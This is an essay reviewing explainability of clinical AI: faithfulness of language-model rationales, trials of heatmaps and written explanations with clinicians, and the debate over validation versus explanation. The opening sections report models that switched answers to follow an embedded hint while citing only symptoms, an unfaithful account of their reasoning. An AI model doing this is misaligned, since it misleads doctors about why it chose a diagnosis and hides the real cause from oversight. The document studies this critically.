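In nearly all their switched answers, GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons but left out the hint that had decided the answer. Even if all of Claude's mentions of the hint were in switched answers, it would have switched about 26 of its 77 answers without mentioning the hint. Mentioning the hint didn't stop Claude from following it. The software that counted mentions searched for set phrases and may have missed subtle ones.

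Following an explicit hint can be reasonable, since the person asking might know the answer. But clinical records often contain similar hints, such as a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. If the model adopts that diagnosis and then cites the symptoms to justify it, the doctor will think she has two independent opinions when she has only one.

A subtler cue, putting the correct answer to every worked example in position B, had almost no effect. The three models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. Not every weakness Turpin and colleagues found has persisted, at least on questions of this kind.

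Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that a model's reasoning relied on. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, and accuracy over all the questions fell slightly, by one to five points. Their conclusion that removals helped more often than they harmed is misleading, because they measured harm among the questions a model had first answered correctly and help among the few it had got wrong (92 and 8 questions for GPT-5). They acknowledge that the 10% is a lower bound on how much the reasons matter, since a diagnosis based on four findings may stay the same when any one of them is removed.

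Changing the patient's description is the medical version of the nursing example. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to the start of 150 MedQA questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers differed from the answers given without a description. Some descriptions contradicted the case, such as a 45-year-old in front of a question about a newborn, so bias can't account for every change. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model.

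Those figures show that the attribute affected the answers, which is the first half of the test, but not whether the rationales mentioned it. Sex can be medically relevant, and a rationale that says "because she is a woman, I considered ectopic pregnancy" gives the doctor something to check. It is worrying when sex changes the decision but the explanation mentions only the symptoms. Even the wording of a question can be a hidden cause, as it was for the answers that flipped in *PSF-Med*.

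### Omission or falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete rationale with an unfaithful one. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the models could generate more text, they mentioned the hint much more often, in some settings up to 90% of the time. A hint could also influence the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it, for example by steering the model towards arguments for the suggested option.

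This is a good reason not to call every omission a lie, and it doesn't depend on medicine, since the experiments used general reasoning tasks. But it helps the doctor less, because if the rationale lists four symptoms and leaves out a referral letter that changed the answer, every sentence may be accurate and she will still be wrong about why the model chose that diagnosis.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took the reasoning two medical vision-language models had written about radiology images, changed one clinical detail, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and had each model continue from the edited text as if it were its own. The answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its medical content altered at most 3.3%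 of answers.

So the reasoning does influence these models' answers, but in roughly a quarter to two fifths of cases the answer didn't follow it. When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time, which makes any single figure for "faithfulness" hard to interpret. The high rates may also overstate how much the models rely on their reasoning, because many edits turned "there is a mass" into "there is no mass" before a yes-or-no question about a mass, and a model can copy that answer without any reasoning.

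When the edit swapped left and right, the answer changed to match in only 17.2% of LLaVA-Med's 29 cases, its lowest rate for any kind of detail, and in 47.4% of MedGemma's 38. These samples are small, but a rationale that names one lung while the answer depends on the other is a serious problem before an operation.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

A doctor who doubts a colleague's reasons can ask what would have changed the colleague's mind. The doctor can ask a language model the same question, but its answer is not reliable. Mayne and colleagues had seven models predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and then name a change that would have altered the prediction. There were only 1,936 possible patients, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find the smallest change that did alter the prediction.

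Without further instructions, the models named changes that usually worked but were far too large. The changes OpenAI's o3 named worked every time, but on average they exceeded the smallest change that would have worked by half the width of the dataset, and in 34% of cases o3 picked the most extreme patient available. A doctor learns nothing about a particular patient from being told that the risk would be low for the youngest possible patient with the lowest blood pressure.

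When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction, the models mostly gave changes too small to alter it. The models found the true minimum for 10–19% of the heart patients. A doctor could lower a patient's blood pressure by the stated amount and find that the prediction hadn't changed.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model had to alter a case just enough to make a specified wrong option correct. In one success, MedGemma 27B doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. That model succeeded in 63.3% of attempts, while the other five together succeeded in only 18%. These success rates are only a rough guide, because some of the specified options may have been impossible to make correct with a small change, and another language model did nearly all the judging. Still,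 MedGemma answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly, which suggests that it is better at picking the right answer than at identifying what the answer depends on.

### Are doctors' own explanations any better?

Doctors' accounts may not match how they reached a judgement either. Zerilli and colleagues asked in a 2019 paper whether people hold algorithms to a double standard. Hatherley and colleagues cite that paper when they defend post-hoc explanations, and add that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence.

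No doctor can give a complete causal account of each decision, so the comparison with doctors is a good reply to anyone who requires one from a tool before using it. Mary, who diagnosed sleep apnoea from a patient's bushy eyebrows, might sincerely have given the shallow breathing as her reason. Hospitals could not employ any doctors if they excluded every adviser whose stated reasons were sometimes incomplete.

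It holds less well for how people use an explanation afterwards. Someone who hears "I would operate if the tumour were smaller" expects the surgeon to operate if the next scan shows a smaller tumour, and can hold her to it. The heart disease experiment shows how often language models break that expectation. But none of the studies described here gave doctors the same test, so it is unknown how much better doctors would do.

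Software is also easier to check than a doctor. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times, with and without a hint, and no run affects the next, whereas a doctor would remember the case. It is therefore reasonable to ask for such evidence from software and not from doctors, even though this applies a different standard to each.

A doctor with a hidden bias affects her own patients, and colleagues with other habits may notice the bias. If a hospital uses a model with a hidden bias, that bias affects every patient the model assesses, and each assessment comes with a fluent justification written for that patient.

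A doctor who doesn't know whether a written rationale gives the tool's real reason can still use it as a list of claims about the patient. If it includes a potassium of 6.1 and a hazy left lung base, she can check the laboratory result and the image to find out whether the answer has good grounds.

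## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong output?

A doctor who gets a reason with a tool's output can check that reason, but she may also find it convincing and stop examining the case. People often follow an automated output instead of making their own assessment, which researchers call automation bias. Only experiments can show whether an explanation reduces or increases this bias.

A useful experiment compares clinicians who see the output alone with clinicians who see the same output plus an explanation. Comparing them with clinicians who have no tool isn't enough, because any benefit might come entirely from the output. The tool also has to be wrong in some cases, and the researchers have to count separately how often clinicians accept right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones.

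Average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose a fictional tool answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them:

| | Output alone | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 80 |

The explanation raises accuracy from 72% to 80%, but clinicians now accept 12 wrong outputs instead of 8. In general,

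accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that clinicians accept, and r is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. In the example, the explanation raises a from 0.75 to 0.90 and lowers r from 0.60 to 0.40. At another hospital, where the tool is right only half the time, the same habits would lower accuracy from 67.5% to 65%. With a very good tool, average accuracy says even less about caught errors. If the tool is right in 95% of cases, rejecting wrong outputs can add at most five points.

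Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, make the same point about joint accuracy. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Hatherley and colleagues list individual studies in which explanations increased automation bias and others in which they reduced over-reliance. Many such experiments use lay people and simple tasks, so trials with practising clinicians are better evidence for medicine.

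### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased tool

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) is the trial closest to the ideal test. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause.

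Each clinician judged two cases without a tool and six with one. For three of the six, the output came from a standard model, and for the other three, it came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the outputs and 231 to see the outputs alone. Without a tool, accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

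| Model | Output alone | Output and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard model did good, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss. The interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. The trial therefore doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless against bias.

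Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps did show the fault, by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay over bone, connect low bone density with old age, and conclude that the model was judging the patient's age rather than the lungs. Few people would manage this while also working out why a patient can't breathe.

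### Heatmaps for lung lesions

Heatmaps did better in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024). They asked 113 US radiologists, with an average of 13.5 years in the job, whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed a lung lesion. All of them saw the tool's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

Seven of the images contained a lesion and 43 did not, so Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of image. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. The difference of 4.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 8.3, calculated from the standard error in the paper.

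Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmap helped only on images without a lesion. The published figures imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of these images with the score alone and about 23% with the heatmap. This reduction saves some patients an unnecessary CT scan.

Senoner and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards for defects. The two groups of experts handled wrong outputs very differently.

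| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: right outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Factory workers: right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers caught more of the tool's errors, while the radiologists caught fewer. The radiologists' drop from 57.7% to 50.8% may be due to chance, and the paper gives no statistical test for it. The tool's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms.

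Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this is true only of the factory workers. Hatherley and colleagues introduce the study as one of radiologists and quote the claim as evidence that heatmaps help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The radiologists' results support only the claim that heatmaps made them more willing to accept a tool that was usually right.

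If the radiologists' habits stayed the same, the formula for accuracy implies that heatmaps would still raise the share of correct decisions for any tool that is right on more than about 42% of images. But the radiologists would also accept more of the tool's errors, leaving those patients worse off, and a hospital might reasonably care more about a missed cancer than about several needless scans.

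The factory workers probably did better because their heatmaps were easier to check. They had a picture of a faultless board beside each product, so they could quickly see whether the highlighted component was missing. A radiologist has no picture of what a patient's lungs would look like without the suspected lesion.

Ease of checking may also explain why heatmaps helped more with lung lesions than with respiratory failure. A radiologist can check for a lesion by looking at one place in the image. Finding the cause of respiratory failure requires the patient's history and blood tests as well as the image, and no single spot is enough to identify it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, proposes a similar explanation for the results of AI tools in general. It suggests that checking a highlighted region takes little effort, while checking a conclusion takes nearly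 as much thought as reaching it independently. The review rightly calls this a hypothesis, because none of the trials tested it.

The tools' errors also differed. In the lesion study, the tool was wrong on one image in ten, so a heatmap that encouraged agreement was bound to raise accuracy. In the respiratory failure trial, a biased model provided the assistance in half of the assisted cases. Senoner and colleagues, apparently referring to that trial, suggest that biased explanations made clinicians trust the good ones less, which would have reduced the benefit of the standard model's heatmaps.

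A third experiment found almost no benefit from adding a heatmap to a tool's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both, and the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. They got the help in a fixed order, so some may already have made up their minds when the heatmap appeared. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

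### Written rationales and citations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether a language model's written rationales help radiologists, 101 of whom took part in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis freely. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

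- 24 had no help.
- 24 saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis and rationale were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 12.2 points more accurate than those who had no help (5.3 to 19.2). However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote a rationale and in 75% when it didn't, a difference of one case in 20. Part of the benefit may come from these more accurate diagnoses.

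Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of GPT-4 being correct. The rationales still showed a benefit in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they no longer found a significant benefit. They object that this leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. That is fair, but GPT-4's advice also differed between formats in those cases.

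The rationales didn't help radiologists catch GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a rationale followed 30.4% of them. Those who saw the diagnosis without a rationale followed 25.0% when the brief accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't. These percentages are based on only four or five wrong diagnoses per group, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

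The benefit came from correct diagnoses, which radiologists followed more often when they had a rationale. They followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the rationale contained errors and 90.8% when it did not. If they had been checking the diagnosis against the rationale, the errors should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. Many may instead have recognised the correct diagnosis when they read it.

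Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists shown that list adopted the model's wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. This is a good reason to avoid such lists, at least with a model that is often wrong, but it doesn't show that physicians catch errors better with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone.

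Citations are another kind of reason, one that gives grounds for an answer without showing how the model produced it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues describe CORA, a system they built that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then answers with links to its sources. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

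The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Everyone saw the citations, so the study can't show whether the citations helped more than CORA's answer alone would have.

In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. When the physician thought that none of the citations supported CORA, the physician nearly always kept the right answer (23 of 25 decisions, or 92%). When at least one citation seemed supportive, the physician kept it in only 8 of 23 decisions (35%, with an interval of 17% to 53%).

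The citations may not have caused this difference. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to rate its sources as supportive, even though they were told to judge the two independently. Relying on the sources was also reasonable. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 65.8% of the others, and a usually reliable signal makes the exceptions harder to catch.

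One trial used GPT-4 and the other used Llama-4 Scout, both of which newer models have since surpassed. Better models should make fewer errors. In Chanda and colleagues' tests without physicians, CORA running on GPT-5 answered 93.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly. But physicians who rarely see their tool make a mistake may check it less, so we can't predict from these trials how many of the remaining errors they would catch.

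Other research suggests that a fluent explanation can increase agreement without improving judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations from a language model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Experience therefore seems to offer some protection, and experiments on lay people may overstate the danger for specialists.

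### Trust is not a measure of judgement

Asking clinicians whether they trust or want explanations is much easier than counting the errors they catch. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They preferred a box around the finding combined with a written report. But across all the kinds of explanation in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

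An explanation can win trust without any content. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues that used placebo explanations, which give no information about the output. People reported about as much trust in the system with these as with real explanations. A trial that compares giving an explanation with giving none therefore can't show whether the content mattered or only the presence of an explanation.

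Medical researchers could add a similar control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one for a tool that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the list of reasons so that the numbers were matched to the wrong inputs, without telling the physicians. If clinicians follow a dose just as readily with shuffled reasons, they aren't using the explanation to check the dose.

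Clinicians can also dislike an explanation. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, trained a network to recognise a group of rare muscle diseases on MRI scans and asked seven expert radiologists about its heatmaps. The network classified scans accurately, but the heatmaps were not anatomically specific enough to be of much clinical use. These diseases often affect only one or two muscle groups in a slice, so a diffuse patch over the thigh doesn't show a radiologist which muscles are affected. This criticism is useful to developers, but the radiologists' satisfaction and trust don't measure how many wrong outputs they would have caught.

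*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians' confidence did not vary with whether a support tool was right. They made the correct diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the tool suggested it and in 40.0% when the tool was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool than without it, but the difference fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

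Clinicians' accounts of how much they rely on AI advice can differ from their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians could report scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. It also cites Prinster and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on the advice, largely without their noticing.

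*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, counts 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched the tool's competence, often with help from relevant explanations or a display of the tool's certainty. In one of these, explanations improved a combined score for agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Like accuracy, however, a combined score can rise even if clinicians reject fewer incorrect recommendations, as long as they accept enough additional correct ones. In three of the 11, clinicians sometimes relied on the tool too much, particularly when they found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

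### Levels that trials have barely reached

Most of this evidence concerns heatmaps, which are feature-level explanations, and written reasons for a single case. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is unusual because it compared three levels directly. Of its 121 participants, 39 saw figures on the tool's performance, 39 saw how much each input had contributed, and 43 saw example cases. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups.

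A few facts about the tool as a whole may therefore help as much as an explanation made for each patient, and they are easier to provide. But every group got some supporting information, so the study doesn't show whether any of it helped more than the output alone. Sensitivity also measures how many of the sick patients participants identified, not how many of the tool's errors they caught.

In the study by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists who saw which features of the image had mattered became more accurate, and more receptive to the tool's advice, than those who saw comparisons with prototypes (example cases). The systematic review of medical imaging describes a randomised study in which 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than LIME's. None of those participants were medical experts, and people who understand an explanation may still not catch an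 error with it.

Each finding inside a concept bottleneck model has a medical name, which ought to make it easier to check. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people such intermediate findings brought their answers closer to the model's without making them more accurate. Participants' trust came to match the model's performance only when they could correct the findings themselves. This suggests that a trial with radiologists should let them change "enlarged heart" to "normal heart" and see how this affects the diagnosis, although leakage could make the result misleading.

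None of the trials described here gave clinicians a model's internal features, few of which have reliable names. Explanations of the whole tool seem a better candidate for the next trial. Clinicians who saw a heatmap highlighting thin bones had to work out that the model was relying on age. A sentence such as "This tool overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" would have told them directly, if someone had already found the fault. None of these trials compared such a warning with a heatmap.

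## Can proof that a tool works replace an explanation of how it works?

If explanations don't reliably help clinicians catch wrong outputs, a hospital could stop asking for them and ask for proof that the tool works. Alex London, the ethicist who called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", argued for this in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They name London as the leading author on one side and, on the other, Luciano Floridi, who wants explicability added to the four established principles of medical ethics.

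### London's argument, premise by premise

1. People expect experts to explain their decisions by cause and effect, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam.
2. Engineers can do this because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors often don't. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood.
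3. Convincing medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible, in the belief that this made cancer less likely to return, until trials refuted the theory.
4. Careful tests are therefore a better reason to trust a treatment than an account of how it works.
5. A less accurate tool harms patients, because it misses more disease or leads to more needless tests.
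6. So where people know little about the causes, accuracy should count for more than explanation.

The evidence for the third premise is strong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though researchers usually had some reason to expect them to work. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people got lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who didn't take the supplements.

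Blackman and Veerapen support the fifth premise by arguing that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can't be better than the best model overall. This is true, but developers never search all possible models. They choose among the models that training finds with limited data, and restricting the search to explainable models may help them find a good one.

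The fourth premise depends on what counts as a careful test, and London wants more than a score on stored cases. He wants developers to validate a tool on several datasets, compare it with existing care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, restrict it to the uses they tested, and keep checking it afterwards.

A tool for emergency calls shows why good test results aren't enough. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that listens to calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it suspects a cardiac arrest, without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster, with slightly lower specificity. But in a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who got its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those working alone. They seem to have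 ignored many of the alerts.

Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have been one cause, though nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons. The tool also raised a fairly large number of false alarms, each of which could send an ambulance to the wrong place. The result counts against relying on accuracy scores but not against London's argument, since it took the kind of trial he asks for to reveal the problem.

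### A tool is not a pill

A drug's molecule is the same in every hospital, but a radiograph classifier's output depends on the X-ray machine, the image software and how staff position the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin's mechanism stays constant while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A classifier whose weights stay fixed after release doesn't change in this way, but it can still go wrong because the conditions in which it is used change.

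Véliz and colleagues imagine a tool that has learned to classify a doubtful scan as serious cancer if the patient lives near a toxic factory. This is justified at first, but then the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The tool keeps classifying scans the same way, so some patients have needless operations. This is hard to notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks just like one cured by surgery. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. But a trial that ended before the factory closed would not have revealed it, so testing has to continue.

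*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes two medical tools. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In real clinics, many pictures were blurred or dark, the system read them badly or not at all, and it became a burden to the nurses. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used software from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning find the hospitals' decision defensible because doctors had little else to guide them at the time. Eight months later, the software was still the same even though the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed.

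Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who claims that drug trial results usually carry over to ordinary care, while a model's performance can drop even at another hospital in the same city. The oedema threshold that failed at Stanford is an extreme example of such a drop.

Local and repeated tests could have found all of these failures, so none of them shows that hospitals needed to understand the calculation. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar reply, and add that a model with a sensible explanation can also fail at a new hospital. The comparison with aspirin makes validation look easier than it is, but that is a reason for more testing, not for explanation. A laboratory test is a closer comparison, because laboratories have to keep recalibrating their equipment.

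### What makes a tool reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that people have good grounds for believing a tool's output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This view, called computational reliabilism, gives a philosophical basis for relying on tests. In their example, if a tool that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, staff have good grounds for believing that a dose is right without knowing how the tool arrived at it.

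Durán had earlier stated the idea more formally with Formanek, for computer simulations:

P(next results are trustworthy, if the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy, if earlier ones came from an unreliable process by luck)

Suppose two fictional tools have each answered ten yes-or-no questions correctly. One of them is right 95% of the time. The other only guesses and has been lucky, which happens about once in a thousand tries. The chance that the next answer is right is 95% for the first and 50% for the second, although their records so far are identical. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for wider evidence of reliability, and take four indicators from the earlier work:

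- Verification and validation: comparing the tool's results with known solutions and with real data. For the radiograph classifier, engineers could check that the software calculates the score correctly, then compare its flags with confirmed diagnoses.
- Robustness analysis: finding out whether a result depends on an accident of how someone built the model. A flag that disappears when someone crops the image slightly would be suspicious.
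- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Expert knowledge: the judgement of specialists who assess the tool and its outputs.

*Response to our reviewers* (2021) adds that the list of indicators is open and unordered, and that trust comes in degrees. It takes from Grote the suggestion that an estimate of the tool's uncertainty could be another indicator, though Grote himself prefers interpretable designs. This flexibility makes the theory easy to accept but hard to apply, because it doesn't specify how much evidence a hospital needs or whether a good history makes up for poor validation.

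Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. A method that explains a model is usually another piece of software, so a user needs a reason to believe it too. If that reason is a further explanation, the same problem arises. This is a good reason not to trust untested heatmaps, but it doesn't rule out explanations. Researchers can check a counterfactual by running the tool again, and a heatmap by hiding parts of the image. If tests can justify trust in a model that nobody understands, they can also justify trust in an explanation method.

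Durán and Jongsma aren't entirely consistent about whether reliability requires transparency. They say it doesn't, but elsewhere in the same paper they call transparency necessary though not sufficient, as Véliz and colleagues noticed. In their response to reviewers, Durán and Jongsma repeat that nobody needs to look inside the algorithm.

### Who built it, and who checks it

Theunissen and Browning consider computational reliabilism essential, but think it deals mainly with how engineers test a tool in the laboratory. They say clinicians also need an *institutional explanation*, which covers who built the tool and for what purpose, how clinicians took part, what the accuracy figures mean in practice, where the tool is likely to fail, and when someone will check it again.

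Theunissen and Browning argue that an accuracy score or a heatmap reassures a clinician only if she has grounds to trust the people behind the tool. They borrow a comparison from Helen Nissenbaum. A consent form is enough for surgery patients because they already trust the training, licensing and supervision of surgeons, not because the form convinces them that the surgery is safe.

The paper describes a friend of one of its authors who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when a tool predicted that another round would make her cancer much less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to have it, but they couldn't tell her how the tool had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, which factors it had used, or when it had last been evaluated. This is a single anecdote, but all of those questions except the one about factors can be answered without knowing how the model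 calculates its predictions.

Theunissen and Browning also discuss the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. London regards its predictions as correct for patients who get the usual care. A ranking of important features would only have put asthma at the top, whereas a note that the model assumes the usual care would have cleared up the confusion. But Theunissen and Browning go too far when they say that an interpretable model would probably not have helped the doctors. A program with readable rules revealed the pattern, and before then nobody knew that the note was necessary.

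Computational reliabilism and institutional explanations both explain a tool as a whole. Two patients with an oedema score of 0.41 would get the same account of the labels, the tests and the threshold. That account gives reasons to rely on outputs of this kind, but it does not mention the haze in one patient's lungs or explain why that patient scored 0.41. It often comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in making it reassuring, so independent checks are important.

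### The patient who isn't average

A tool can work well on average but badly for patients of a particular kind. Suppose a fictional tool finds 90% of all cases of a disease but only 60% in a subgroup that makes up one patient in 20:

| | Patients with the disease | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 870 | 80 | 91.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

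The tool misses 40% of patients in the subgroup and 8.4% of other patients, a nearly fivefold difference. The overall figure barely reflects this, because the tool's sensitivity would be only 1.6 points higher if it worked as well for the subgroup as it does for other patients.

Something similar happened with the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood. Theunissen and Browning report that the people in the original tests were mostly white. In 2020 a study found that the device often overestimated oxygen in people with darker skin, making them seem less ill than they were. The principle behind the device was known, but it had not been tested on enough people with darker skin.

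Better validation can meet this objection for any subgroup that someone thinks to test, if the study is large enough. A study with 100 sick patients would include only about five from the subgroup in the table. If the tool found three of them, that might be chance, because a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% finds three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time. Among 20 subgroups of this size, one or two would look this bad by chance. Developers can solve this by recruiting extra patients from small subgroups.

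The number of subgroups grows quickly, however. Five age bands, two sexes, three skin tones, four types of scanner and two levels of kidney function make 240 combinations, so a study of 1,000 sick patients would have about four people in each on average. Some groups also share a trait that nobody has recorded.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch contrast these tools with drugs. Even if nobody knows how a drug works, a doctor can find out the age, sex and ethnicity of the people who tried it. But these facts describe the trial, not the mechanism, and a manufacturer can publish the same kind of facts about a tool. Blackman and Veerapen answer a similar argument this way, saying that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data. She can do so only for characteristics that someone recorded and published.

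Validation covers only the groups that someone decided to test. Explanations can help find groups that nobody thought of, as when heatmaps led DeGrave and colleagues to notice the lettering on COVID-19 radiographs.

### When doctor and tool disagree

Suppose the tool flags oedema and the radiologist sees none. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen calls such a conflict with a black box "rationally irresolvable", because the tool gives the radiologist no reasons to compare with her own.

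A doctor who disagrees with a tool can weigh its answer against her own if she knows how often each of them is right. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases and she is right in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The tool is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, while she is right and the tool is wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, the tool is right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69%, so without further information she should side with the tool.

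But mistakes often aren't independent. In the Copenhagen trial, the dispatchers and the tool missed the same patients, though the tool missed fewer. Better validation can deal with this by recording disagreements and finding out which side was right, ideally for different kinds of cases.

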